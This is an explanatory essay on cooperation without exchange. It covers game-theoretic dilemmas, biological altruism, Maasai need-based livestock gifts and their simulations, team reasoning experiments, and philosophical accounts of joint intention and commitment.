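# Cooperation for a Shared Purpose: Sacrifice Without Exchange in Organisms, People and Artificial Agents

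## What is cooperation for a shared purpose, and how does it differ from exchange?

Cooperation for a shared purpose is cooperation in which agents make sacrifices because doing so serves a goal they share or a whole they belong to, whether or not they get anything back. Researchers usually contrast it with exchange, or transactional cooperation, in which one party helps on condition of a return, now or later, from the party it helps or from others. A baker who sells bread is exchanging, and so is a nurse who takes a colleague's night shift because she expects someone to take hers in June. A honeybee that dies stinging an intruder at the hive gets nothing back, and neither does a volunteer who drowns during a rescue, but it is far from obvious that the bee and the volunteer are doing the same kind of thing. Biologists, economists, psychologists, philosophers and, more recently, designers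 of artificial agents have all worked on such cases, often using the same terms with different meanings.

### The problem that exchange solves

Much of the theory starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
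|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. You get more by defecting either way, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) uses 5, 3, 0 and −1 instead, but the argument depends only on the order of the four numbers.

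The public goods game extends the problem to a group of N players. Each holds one unit and may keep it or put it into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all N players, contributors or not, so each contributed unit returns m/N to the person who gave it. With N = 4 and m = 2, everyone ends with 2 if everyone contributes. But a player who keeps her unit while the other three contribute ends with 2.5, and they end with 1.5. Whenever m lies between 1 and N, each player does better by keeping her unit, but all of them do worse if everyone keeps than if everyone contributes.

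Exchange gets players out of the prisoner's dilemma by making future help depend on what they do now. In direct reciprocity, I help you because you will help me later. Suppose that each round has an even chance of being followed by another, and that each player stops cooperating for good once the other defects. The players can then expect two rounds. Steady cooperation earns 6 on average, while defecting at once earns 5 in the first round and an average of 1 after that. The totals are equal, so any higher chance of meeting again favours cooperation. In indirect reciprocity, the return comes from third parties, who help those with a reputation for helping. This is more demanding because players have to learn how strangers behaved. In *The Cognitive and Communicative Demands of Cooperation*, Gärdenfors (2007) argues for analysing kinds of cooperation by the cognition and communication they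 require.

A conditional helper doesn't have to track how much help it has given and received, though. In one of Aktipis's own simulations, some agents always cooperated but left any partner who defected, so their help to a partner ended when that partner's help did. Unless new partners were easy to find, these agents did better than every other strategy she entered, including tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move.

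### Altruism in offspring and altruism in motive

In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) try to clarify the terms biologists use for social behaviour. They call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's lifetime production of offspring and raises the recipient's, and mutually beneficial if it raises both. Cooperation includes all altruism but only some mutual benefit, because the act must help another individual and selection must favour it at least partly because it helps. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but it is a by-product and not cooperation, since elephants would drop it even if there were no beetles. When two species of bacteria live on each other's waste, that waste is also a by-product. It becomes cooperation if one species evolves to produce more of it because a better-fed partner yields more in return.

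By these definitions, reciprocity is not altruism, because a player who withholds help today loses more in later benefits than they save. The biologist Robert Trivers, though, called it "reciprocal altruism" in 1971.

The definitions also count absolute numbers of offspring. Suppose a member of a pair pays a cost x to produce a benefit of 3x, which the two split. The helper gets back 1.5x and is x/2 better off, while the idle partner is 1.5x better off. Some theorists call the helper "weakly altruistic" because it has fallen behind its partner. West and colleagues reply that the helper has gained relative to the population at large, which determines whether a gene spreads. They extend the point to public goods games with m below N, where the contributor does lose resources. If groups compete, and a group with no contributors reproduces at only a fraction P of the rate of a group with one,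 a lone contributor still does better than the members of the idle group when m > P(N − 1)/(1 − P). In the four-player game above, this holds for any P below 0.4. So an act that looks like a sacrifice for the group when the actor is compared with its neighbours can still leave the actor with more offspring than it would otherwise have had.

Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism can be an altruist without consciously wishing to help. The encyclopedia's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* frames the philosophical dispute between egoism and altruism as one about human motivation. An act can be altruistic in one of these senses but not the other. A mother who loves her child and wants nothing from it has an altruistic motive, but a biologist would not count her care as altruism, because raising her own offspring adds to her direct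 fitness. A childless man who pays for his nephew's schooling to impress his employer may be a biological altruist with an egoistic motive.

### What would make the agent stop?

We can sort most cases by asking what change would make the agent stop helping. Reciprocal help ends when the agent no longer expects a return, as in a round that both players know is the last, or with a partner who cannot repay when nobody is watching. An elephant helps beetles by dropping dung, but it would continue if every beetle died and would stop only if dropping dung no longer suited it. Coerced help ends when the coercion does, for example when a guard leaves.

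For help to kin, the question "what would make it stop?" has one answer for the animal and another for the trait. A small bird that feeds any chick gaping in its nest will keep feeding a cuckoo chick, so the individual bird does not stop when the chick is unrelated. Over many generations, however, selection would stop favouring the habit if the chicks in the nest were seldom the bird's relatives. Hamilton's rule, which a later section explains, makes this condition exact. Biologists distinguish the mechanism that produces a behaviour from the survival value that maintains it. For cells and insects, which may have no motives, the question has to be about mechanism or selection.

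Help given out of general benevolence stops, or goes to someone else, when that person needs it more. A donor who gives to whoever is worst off, for example, has no reason to favour her own town. Help for a shared purpose, by contrast, ends when the group has reached its goal, when the act can no longer advance that goal, or when the agent no longer belongs to the group, but it doesn't end just because the agent will get nothing in return.

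The test is hard to apply because people often act from several motives at once. A soldier may hold a position out of loyalty to the unit, for pay and from fear of a court martial, and an observer learns which of these keeps the soldier there only when one of them goes away.

### Four things people call a shared purpose

"Shared purpose" can refer to four different conditions. *Common interest* means that what benefits one member benefits the others, whatever any of them wants or thinks. *Concern for the group's payoff* means caring about the others' results, or the group's total, as well as one's own. *Group identification* means treating the group, rather than oneself, as the unit that chooses and acts. A *joint commitment* is one that members hold together and that none of them may drop without answering to the others.

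Picture four farms beside a river dyke. A breach would flood three of them, while the fourth stands on a rise and stays dry.

- Anna loathes her neighbours and mends the bank because her own field lies behind it. She has a common interest with them and nothing more.
- Clara, on the rise, has nothing to lose, but she would be sorry to see the others ruined, so she brings sandbags. That is concern without common interest. She still decides as one person, and if she expects nobody else to come she stays at home.
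- Bram asks what the four of them should do, sees that each end of the bank needs two people, and goes to his end. He identifies with the group (the reasoning he uses, team reasoning, is the next section's subject). He has promised nothing and could leave at noon without owing anyone an explanation.
- Joost has sold his land, moves away next week and would not mind seeing Anna's field under water. But he and Anna agreed to keep watch in turns, and if he walks off she can call him to account.

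These differences change what a theory has to explain. Concern, for example, changes the payoffs. If a player in the prisoner's dilemma adds w times the other's payoff to her own, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so she cooperates if w is above two-thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so she cooperates if w is above one quarter. When w is above two-thirds, she therefore does better by cooperating whatever the other player does, and the dilemma disappears without group reasoning or promises.

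### Gifts and loans among the Maasai

Maasai and other Maa-speaking herders in Kenya and Tanzania have separate institutions for giving and lending livestock. *Need-Based Transfers Enhance Resilience to Shocks* (Campennì, Cronk and Aktipis, 2021) describes both. *Osotua*, the word for umbilical cord, is a partnership that often grows out of a childhood friendship. Partners may ask only when they are in real need, and only for as much as they need. The gift creates no debt, talk of payment is out of place, and nobody expects gifts to balance out even in the long run. *Esile* means debt, and the borrower has to repay. A herder might borrow this way to get an animal to sell, or a particular kind of animal for a ceremony. Samburu herders avoid *esile* with brothers, in-laws and *osotua* partners because they could not argue with such people over an unpaid debt.

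Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues have compared the two rules in a series of herd simulations. In the basic design, two households start with 70 animals each. Herds grow by 3.4% a year on average, and each herd has a 10% risk each year of a disaster that kills about 30% of its animals. A household needs at least 64 animals and drops out if its herd stays below that number for two consecutive years.

Under the need rule, a household with fewer than 64 animals asks for what it lacks, and its partner gives as much of that as it can without falling below 64. Under the debt rule, a household asks at the same point, but its partner lends only if no earlier loan is outstanding, and only up to a credit limit. The borrower repays as soon as it can without falling below 64. If it hasn't repaid after five years, the lender refuses its requests from then on.

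Pairs of households that followed the need rule survived longer than pairs that shared nothing or pairs that kept track of debts. Aktipis told the Templeton Foundation that the size of the gain from *osotua* rules had shocked her, but the gain over lending is much smaller. Campennì and colleagues put the households into networks of 30 to 100 and varied the shape of the network and the chance that a disaster would strike everyone at once. They ran each of 528 combinations 10,000 times, for 100 simulated years. With 30 households and a 10% chance of a common shock, a random run under the need rule beat a random run under the debt rule about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With 100 households, the figure was 52%. Once the chance of a common shock passed 70%, both rules did equally badly. The debt rule did not reliably win in any setting.

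The need rule has an advantage because givers keep all their partners, while lenders cut off defaulters, some of whom would have had animals to spare in a later bad year. The Human Generosity Project's *What are “Need-Based Transfers”?* explains that lending suits predictable needs, because people can then plan a balanced exchange. Ranchers in the American Southwest likewise trade labour for predictable work such as branding and round-ups, but help without repayment after an injury or a death.

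### Is it insurance under another name?

The simulations make *osotua* look very much like mutual insurance. Herders try to find partners in other ecological zones, so that one drought will not ruin both. Townsend, Aktipis and Cronk wrote in Anthropology News that the gifts are meant to keep partners alive, and the relationships with them intact, for when the giver is in need. This is called fitness interdependence, meaning that each party has a stake in the other's survival and reproduction. It is a form of common interest that can exist between people who care nothing for each other.

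An ordinary insurance contract, however, has premiums and a list of covered losses, and *osotua* partners seem not to insist on either. Lightner, Pisor and Hagen (2023), in *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need*, asked 218 Maasai in northern Tanzania to imagine that they owned twenty cows and that an *osotua* partner had asked for some. About half were told that the partner had lost animals in a drought, and the rest that he needed bridewealth to marry a second wife. The average offer was 2.8 cows for the drought and 2.4 for the wedding, and only one person refused. An insurer could not stay in business for long if it paid nearly as much for a wedding as for a drought. These answers were about imaginary cattle, though, and people might be more cautious with real herds.

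Even so, the generosity does not refute the insurance reading. Lightner and colleagues also rebuilt the herd simulation and added two ways of cheating, asking without need and refusing when able to give. Needless requests barely reduced survival in the partnership over 50 years. Refusals reduced it a great deal, and more in larger partnerships. A self-interested partner who could not tell a real need from a pretended one would therefore do well to give. This argument has a gap, because every member of a simulated partnership had the same tendency to refuse. The results show how stinginess affects a partnership of stingy people, but leave open how a single refuser would fare among fifteen generous partners, which is the position that tempts players in the public goods game.

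If *osotua* is insurance, people should give less once they no longer need it. Townsend, Aktipis and Cronk cite work by the geographers Timothy Baird and Clark Gray, who found that as Maasai households come to depend less on herding, they put less effort into restocking other people's herds and exchange gifts less often. That fits the insurance reading, though households that herd less may also have fewer cattle to give. A sharper test would be whether people give to a partner who can never help in return, such as an old man without heirs. Lightner and colleagues varied how badly the partner needed the cows, but not his ability to reciprocate.

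The simulations therefore support the view that *osotua* benefits both partners in the long run. It differs from a loan because gifts depend on need and don't have to balance out. Neither the simulations nor the interviews have shown whether a herder who gives five cows is acting for the partnership or for his own future safety.

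## Can it be rational to ask what "we" should do?

Bram, the farmer, asked what the four households should do about the dyke and then went to his end of the bank. It seems more direct to ask only what he himself should do. Some economists and philosophers hold that these are different questions, and that a rational person can sometimes work out what "we" should do when the question of what "I" should do has no answer. Their main evidence is an easy game that almost everyone gets right.

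### An easy game with no answer

Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, illustrate a game called Hi-Lo with two neighbours who enter a burning house from different sides. Two children are in one room and a third is in another. The neighbours cannot talk to each other, each has time to reach only one room, and a rescue works only if both go to the same one. In Hi-Lo, the players gain only if their choices match, and one match is better for both than the other. Here the payoff is the number of children saved.

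| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| You choose High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| You choose Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matches are Nash equilibria, because your best reply is whichever option you expect the other player to choose. But you can't simply assume that she will choose High, because she has a reason to do so only if she expects you to, and she is in exactly your position. Game theorists normally assume that both players are rational, that both know this, that each knows the other knows it, and so on, but no number of these steps gives either player a first reason to choose High. Yet Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden reported in 2010 that virtually everyone chooses it.

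Assuming that the other player is equally likely to choose High or Low does not justify choosing High. On that assumption, High has an average payoff of 1 and Low has an average payoff of a half. But if this reasoning were sound, the other player would also follow it and choose High for certain, so the assumption of even odds would be wrong. The same assumption also leads to a bad choice in the Stag Hunt, a game closely related to Hi-Lo that goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. The payoffs below are the game theorist Robert Aumann's.

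| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| You hunt hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If both hunters go after the stag, neither gains by switching alone, and both do better than in any other outcome. But if the other hunter is equally likely to choose either animal, going after the hare yields 7.5 on average and going after the stag yields 4.5. The stag is the better choice only if you are more than seven-eighths sure that your partner will choose it too. Aumann argued that a promise would not make you any surer. A hunter who means to chase hares also wants you to go after the stag, because he then gets 8 instead of 7, so he would make the same promise as an honest partner. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had proposed, as an extra rule of rationality, that players choose the equilibrium that is best for all of them. They regarded the rule as a stopgap,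 and Harsanyi gave it up after Aumann's argument convinced him.

### Caring about the other player doesn't settle it

Both neighbours want to save as many children as they can, so selfishness isn't the problem, but neither has a reason to pick the first room that doesn't depend on the other picking it. Gold and Colman (2018) generalise this point in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. Suppose a player gives weight λ to her own payoff x and weight 1 − λ to the other's payoff y, so that she maximises λx + (1 − λ)y. In Hi-Lo, x and y are equal in every cell, so the weighted sum is x whatever λ is, and a complete egoist and a complete altruist face the same payoff table.

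In the Stag Hunt, concern does some good. With equal weights, a mismatch is worth 4 to each hunter, two stag hunters still get 9 and two hare hunters still get 7. You now need to be only three-eighths sure of your partner, but chasing hares together is still an equilibrium. (A hunter who gave her own payoff less than an eighth of the weight would go after the stag whatever the other did. No weighting does the same for Hi-Lo.)

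The effect of concern for the other player in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, giving the other's payoff the same weight as one's own is more than enough to make both players cooperate. But suppose a lone defector gets 4, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each and a lone cooperator gets −1. With equal weights, cooperating against a cooperator is then worth 3, compared with 1.5 for defecting, but cooperating against a defector is worth only 1.5, compared with 2 for defecting. Mutual defection is therefore stable again. Gold and Colman write that equal weights turn the first of these games into Hi-Lo, but by this arithmetic only the second becomes Hi-Lo.

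### Choosing a cell instead of a row

Team reasoning, which the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed from the 1990s, starts from the question "What do we want, and what should I do to play my part in achieving it?" A team reasoner looks for the combination of actions that would be best for the group. If there is exactly one, she does her part in it. If several are equally good, the theory may not determine what she should do. In Hi-Lo, someone reasoning as an individual picks one of two rows and has to guess which column the other player will pick. A team reasoner compares all four cells, sees that the best outcome is for both players to choose High, and chooses High.

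According to Gold and Colman, the player now ranks outcomes by how good they are for the group, and she treats the group as the agent that chooses. The new ranking alone leaves Hi-Lo unchanged, so they conclude that the change of agent is what matters. Ordinary individual choice becomes the special case of a team with one member.

Your choice of High may still be wasted if the other player is not a team reasoner. Individual reasoners were stuck in a circle because each would choose High only if she expected the other to, and neither could justify that expectation. Two players who both know that they are team reasoners avoid this circle, because each can work out the other's choice from the payoffs alone. The remaining uncertainty is whether the other player thinks of the two of you as a team.

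### Not knowing who is on the team

Bacharach built this uncertainty into the theory. Each player identifies with the group with probability ω, and those who identify know ω. The others reason as individuals, so they defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Identifiers ask which plan they should follow to give the group the highest expected payoff, given that some players will not follow any plan.

Take the dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and −1, and let the group's payoff be the sum of the two. If the plan is to cooperate, both players do so with probability ω² and the total is 6. With probability 2ω(1 − ω) only one of them cooperates and the total is 3. With probability (1 − ω)² both defect and the total is 4. The expected total is

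6ω² + 6ω(1 − ω) + 4(1 − ω)² = 4 − 2ω + 4ω².

If the plan is to defect, the total is 4 for certain. Cooperating therefore gives the team a higher expected total only when 4ω² exceeds 2ω, that is, when ω is above one half. Below that, cooperators too often cooperate alone, which lowers the pair's total from 4 to 3.

| ω | Expected total if identifiers cooperate | Expected payoff of an identifier | Expected payoff of a non-identifier |
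|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 4.24 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.75 | 4.75 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | – |

When ω is between one half and three-quarters, the plan raises the team's payoff but lowers the payoff of the people who carry it out. At ω = 0.6, an identifier expects 1.4, but she would have had 2 if everyone had defected. In this sense she makes a sacrifice, and nothing in the plan gives her a return later.

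The calculation also shows how team reasoning differs from concern for the group's payoff. Suppose ω is 0.8 and a player wants the highest total but chooses only her own action. If she thinks other identifiers will cooperate, she expects a total of 5.4 from cooperating and 3.2 from defecting. If she thinks they will defect, she expects 3 from cooperating and 4 from defecting. Either belief is self-fulfilling when the identifiers share it, so players who all want the highest total could still all defect. A team reasoner compares the expected totals of the two plans, 4.96 if all identifiers cooperate and 4 if they all defect, and cooperates.

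With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected total is 2 + 6ω − 2ω² if identifiers cooperate and 2 if they defect, so there is no threshold and cooperating is better for the team at any ω above zero. A lone cooperator raises the pair's total from 2 to 5. In Bacharach's theory, a team reasoner would therefore cooperate even with someone she knew would defect, taking 0 herself and giving the other player 5.

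Sugden thinks this goes too far. In his theory, people reason as a team only when they have reason to believe that the others will too, and only for outcomes that benefit everyone involved. The assurance might come from an established convention or a public announcement. In his later work, each member must do better than her maximin payoff, the most she could guarantee herself whatever the others did. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, the maximin payoff is 1, so a team reasoner would never knowingly accept the lone cooperator's 0. If Bram went to his end of the bank without knowing whether anyone would come to the other end, Bacharach's theory could cover him but Sugden's could not.

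### What people do in experiments

Hi-Lo itself is poor evidence for team reasoning because most rival theories also predict that people will choose High. The main rival theory is that people reason only a few steps ahead. In the simplest version, a player at level 0 picks at random, a player at level 1 chooses the best reply to level 0, a player at level 2 chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. A level-1 player makes the coin-toss calculation and chooses High. That calculation failed to explain what two fully rational players should think, but it may describe how ordinary people think.

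Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) tested the theories against each other in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*. They gave 81 people, mostly students, five games with three options each and paid them for one game drawn at random. In every game, the only equilibrium was for both players to choose E, but both earned more if they both chose C. The last column below shows the best choice against someone who picks at random.

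| Game | Chose C (best for the pair) | Chose D | Chose E (equilibrium) | Level-1 choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | C |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E |

In every game, most players chose C. The largest majority was 86%, but in that game one step of reasoning also leads to C, so the result cannot help decide between the theories. Game 5 is more informative because no number of steps leads a self-interested player to C. E paid £9 and C paid £8 if the other player chose C, and otherwise E paid £7 and C paid £5. Even so, 44 of the 81 players chose C. This does not single out team reasoning, because about 80% of them expected their partner to choose C too, and anyone with that expectation who wanted the highest combined payoff would also choose C.

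The same people also responded to four short stories, in which each option gave one sum to the chooser and another to the partner. In a story about collecting for charity, the option with the highest combined payoff gave the chooser £1 less and the partner £2 more than the selfish option did. In a story about a prize draw, it gave the chooser £1 less and the partner £4 more. Only 23% chose it in the prize draw, where the partner gained more, against 59% in the charity story. In both stories, all the money went to the players. This fits Bacharach's view that whether people think as "we" depends on how they frame the situation, though a story about charity may make people more generous.

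Games of pure coordination avoid this confusion between team reasoning and generosity, because both players always get the same amount. In one such game, four cards are worth 10, 10, 10 and 9 points, and two players each win the value of a card if they both pick it. Each sees the cards in a different order, so they have no shared way to tell the tens apart. If both pick the nine, they are certain to get 9 points each, but if both pick a ten, they match only one time in three and expect 3.3. A team reasoner therefore picks the nine. A level-1 player, who expects the other to choose at random, picks a ten because every card is equally likely to match and a ten is worth more. Players at higher levels then pick tens too.

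Experiments with such games have given mixed results. According to Colman and Gold, one of two experiments by Bardsley and colleagues strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported limited steps of reasoning. In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) count work by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden among several studies in which some choices fit only one theory and some only the other. They also take from that work a distinction between sophisticated team reasoners, who work out the best joint plan, and naive ones, who look for the odd card out. With five tens and a 1, the sophisticated player picks a ten, because a one-in-five chance of 10 is worth 2 on average, more than a sure 1. The naive player picks the 1.

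Team reasoning predicts, and limited steps does not, that people who identify more with their partner will more often pick the team's card. Thom and colleagues tested this by trying to create identification among 632 online participants. Half of them counted words such as "we" and "our" in a text, played with someone of the same nationality and political preference, and shared one roll of a die that could triple both players' winnings. The others read about "they" and rolled separately. The treatment did not detectably raise scores on a scale of felt closeness to the partner, and it did not change choices. Across all participants, those who felt closer made more team choices, but the correlation was only 0.18, so closeness accounted for about 3% of the variation.

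In a second laboratory experiment, 220 people each came with a friend, and the researchers paired some with their friend and others with a stranger. Friends felt much closer to each other than strangers did, but made about as many team choices, averaging 10.0 out of 20 against 9.6 for strangers, with no reliable difference. When the researchers grouped participants by their overall pattern of choices, 46% of strangers and 21% of friends fell into the team-reasoning cluster. Strangers who felt closer to their partner tended to make more team choices (a correlation of 0.25). This was not true of friends, who seem to have tried to guess what their partner would do. Friends were no better than strangers at matching their partner's choices.

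These findings make it hard to believe that feeling close to someone is enough to produce team reasoning. They are weaker evidence against the theory itself, because the scale measures only closeness, and a person can feel close to a friend without treating the two of them as a single agent. Participants also completed the scale after playing, so their choices could have influenced their answers. The first experiment counts against another explanation of coordination, that people expect others to choose as they do. Participants in the "we" condition rated their partners as more similar to themselves, but this made no difference to how they played.

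Other tests have also produced mixed results. In Butler's 2012 experiments, which Colman and Gold review, choices were broadly consistent with team reasoning, but Bacharach's ω did not predict how many people would make them. In two 2014 experiments that compared three theories, level-1 reasoning predicted choices best, and team reasoning also helped to explain them.

### Does the agent really have to change?

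No way of weighting the two players' results singles out High, but payoffs can depend on more than results. Suppose a player cares about which joint actions she takes part in, and values each of her own actions by the best outcome the pair could reach if she takes it. High is then worth 2 to her and Low 1, whatever the other player does. If this value has weight δ and her ordinary payoff has weight γ, then against someone who chooses Low, High is worth 2δ and Low is worth γ + δ. When δ is larger than γ, mutual Low is no longer an equilibrium, and a player who reasons entirely as an individual chooses High.

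So a change in payoffs can lead players to choose High, as team reasoning does. But this shows little, because we could reproduce any theory that names one action for each player by giving players 1 for doing what it predicts and 0 for anything else. This would work just as well for a theory that everyone chooses Low. The player also has to rank the pair's outcomes before she can know the best one she can reach through High, and that ranking is the first step of team reasoning.

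If the numbers in the table are pounds, players may well care about other things too, and it makes sense to add those in. But game theorists usually intend payoffs to include everything the players care about, in which case changing the numbers gives the players a different game and leaves Hi-Lo unsolved. Someone who prefers the payoff account can still reply that both accounts fit the choices people make, and that experimenters observe only those choices, not whether people reason as individuals or as a group. Hi-Lo shows that ordinary concern for others is not enough to solve the game, but it cannot by itself prove that people reason as groups.

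Team reasoning treats a group as an agent without supposing that it has a mind separate from its members' minds. Each neighbour in the burning house does his own thinking and moving, but the plan he works out is for both of them. Economists have long modelled firms, families and political parties as single agents. Gold and Colman add that treating an individual player as a single agent is also a simplification. Someone who wants to stop smoking tomorrow and wants a cigarette tomorrow evening can be modelled as a series of momentary selves with conflicting preferences. We usually treat those selves as one agent without supposing that anything exists over and above them.

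### What does the team want?

The ω calculation defined the group's goal by adding up the members' payoffs. This is the obvious method, but it requires a common unit, which utilities in game theory do not have. Colman and Gold compare adding two people's utilities to adding 70 degrees Fahrenheit in New York to 30 degrees Celsius in London. Bacharach left the group's goal open and required only that an outcome rank higher if it is better for some members and worse for none. This rule does not rank outcomes when one member gains and another loses, so it allows a goal that sacrifices one member for the rest. Bacharach suggested that group identification could explain why suicide bombers are willing to die for a cause.

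In Sugden's account, team members pursue their common interests instead, and he rejects any total to maximise. This avoids comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and nobody has to accept being the one who loses. As a result, team reasoning can explain cooperation for mutual benefit but not deliberate sacrifice. His later version also loses some of the theory's original appeal, because it counts a convention of choosing Low in Hi-Lo as a solution, since mutual Low gives each player 1, which is more than either could guarantee alone.

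### Can reason tell you to join?

Gold and Colman argue that once a player identifies with the group, it is rational for her to do her part, in the same sense in which it is rational for an individual to pursue her own ends. It is harder to say whether she ought to identify with the group. The philosopher Susan Hurley pointed out that an individual can see that a group she belongs to could bring about results she prefers to any she could bring about alone. That seems to give her a reason to join, but judged by her own preferences, she would do best in a prisoner's dilemma if the other player joined and she did not. In Hi-Lo, joining benefits her only if the other player also joins, and the other player's decision depends on hers in the same way.

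Gold and Colman doubt that any argument of this kind can succeed. Reasoning about means and ends requires an agent who has those ends, so the agent must be settled before the reasoning starts. Someone who asks "Should I think as myself or as one of us?" is already asking as an individual. Moral theories can supply a standpoint outside both. A utilitarian, for example, might join whichever team would do the most good, but her moral end does not come from rationality in this narrow sense. Bacharach thought that people do not choose to identify with a group. They find themselves seeing a situation as "ours", much as they might see a pattern in a picture. Sugden thinks people can choose to reason as a team when everyone stands to gain, but he denies that rationality requires it.

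## What does a joint commitment add to having the same goal?

Bram can use team reasoning to work out which end of the dyke to go to, but not what he owes the others if he leaves at noon. Joost does owe Anna something, because they agreed to keep watch in turns. Philosophers disagree about what such an agreement creates, and many of them test their answers on a case that John Searle published in 1990.

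Searle imagines a graduating business school class whose members have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, according to which people who pursue their own interests end up benefiting everyone. Each graduate decides to help humanity by getting as rich as she can, and knows that the others have decided the same. In the first version, they make no pact and go their separate ways. In the second, before they part, they make a solemn pact that each of them will help humanity in this way. The graduates have the same goal and careers in both versions, but Searle holds that they act collectively only in the second.

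### Why the same goal is not enough

The philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had proposed three conditions for taking part in a group's action. A member intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. (People mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that the others believe it, and so on.) The graduates without a pact seem to meet all three conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, Searle thought that the missing element was cooperation. But a definition can't simply require each graduate to intend "her part in our cooperation", because that phrase uses the notion it is meant to explain.

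Searle therefore treated the intention behind "we are doing this" as basic, a state of one person's mind that can't be reduced to ordinary intentions. A person can have it by mistake. For example, someone pushing a stalled car may think "we are pushing" when the man beside her is only stretching his calves. Since she can have this intention without a partner, it can't by itself be a commitment to one. Searle therefore distinguishes the two versions but doesn't explain what the pact does.

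Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, criticises Searle for rejecting Tuomela and Miller's analysis because of one counterexample, and for never defining the collective intention he put in its place. The second criticism is stronger, because Searle's final formula for a cook who makes a sauce with someone else by stirring has the same form as his formula for a man who fires a gun by pulling the trigger. But one sound counterexample is enough to refute a definition, and the graduates are not the only one. Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, argue that the core of the standard analyses makes every Nash equilibrium the result of collective intentions. For example, drivers who all keep right are in equilibrium, because each wants to keep right as long as the others do, but they are not doing anything together.

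One remedy is to define the collective intention by the team reasoning that leads to it. This would exclude the drivers if each thinks only of her own safety. But it would not fully separate Searle's two versions, because a graduate could ask what "we" should do for humanity and conclude that each graduate should get rich, without having promised anyone anything.

Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, thinks that ordinary intentions are enough for people to act together intentionally, if those intentions have the right content. Each member must intend that all of them bring about the result by following a shared plan. In his best example, two house painters both want to use Sherman-Williams paint. Each wrongly believes that the other will insist on Benjamin Moore, so each secretly fills the other's Benjamin Moore can with Sherman-Williams. They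 both use Sherman-Williams, as each intended, but they don't do so together intentionally, because each relies on a trick rather than a shared plan. The graduates without a pact fail Ludwig's test more simply, because each forms her intention without reference to the others.

### Bratman's meshing plans

Michael Bratman also builds joint action out of individual intentions, but he focuses mostly on how they fit together. In what he calls shared cooperative activity, each of us intends that we do the thing, and that we do it because of both our intentions and through subplans that mesh, meaning that we can carry them all out together. Neither of us coerces the other, each is ready to help the other if she needs it, and all of this is common knowledge between us.

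If you plan to paint our house green all over and I plan to paint it purple all over, we don't yet share an intention to paint it. It also isn't enough for our plans to happen to fit, because each of us must be prepared to adjust if they stop fitting. Bratman's conditions also exclude what he calls going to New York together "in the Mafia sense", where I get us there by locking you in the boot of my car.

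Without a pact, the graduates don't intend their plans to mesh. If two of them try to buy the same factory, their goal of helping humanity gives neither a reason to consult the other. With the pact, they still compete for the factory, but they have agreed to compete, as two chess players agree to play a game that only one can win. They can therefore share an intention. They may not meet Bratman's full standard, though, because a pact to be selfish doesn't require a graduate to help a classmate whose firm is failing.

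David Velleman has pointed out a difficulty with "I intend that we paint the house". To intend something is to settle it, and if the activity is shared, I can't settle on my own what we do. Bratman replies that I can intend something that depends on you if I can reasonably predict that you will do your part, just as people plan an afternoon on the beach without controlling the weather. Predicting that a friend will keep an appointment doesn't make her any less free to miss it, although some readers find it odd to treat a partner like the weather. The reply therefore seems good enough when the partners already know each other's minds, but it is less helpful in explaining how two people get started when each is waiting for the other.

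### Gilbert's walkers

Margaret Gilbert starts with the example of Jack and Sue walking together. If Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him in a way that a stranger on the same path is not. Gilbert infers that Jack owes it to Sue to keep to a pace she can manage, and that she owes him the same.

She attributes this to a joint commitment, which begins once everyone involved has openly expressed readiness to enter it. After that, no member can cancel it alone. Someone who decides on her own to go for a walk can simply change her mind, but if Jack and Sue are jointly committed to walking together, Jack needs Sue's agreement to be released.

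Suppose that one of the graduates gives up business after ten years to nurse the sick. On this account, the pact entitles the others to reproach her for breaking her word, even if humanity is better off with one more nurse. Without the pact, they might think her foolish, but she would have done them no wrong.

Bratman objects that people can act together without owing each other anything. In his example, a pillager and a lazy plunderer raid a village together, and the plunderer neglects his share of the looting. Bratman says the pillager has no right to complain, because nobody should be looting at all. When partners do have obligations, he thinks they come from a general moral principle that we should meet expectations we have deliberately raised. Gilbert replies that the plunderer has a non-moral obligation to his partner in particular. She accepts that this kind of obligation would bind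 even someone whose partners had coerced him into joining.

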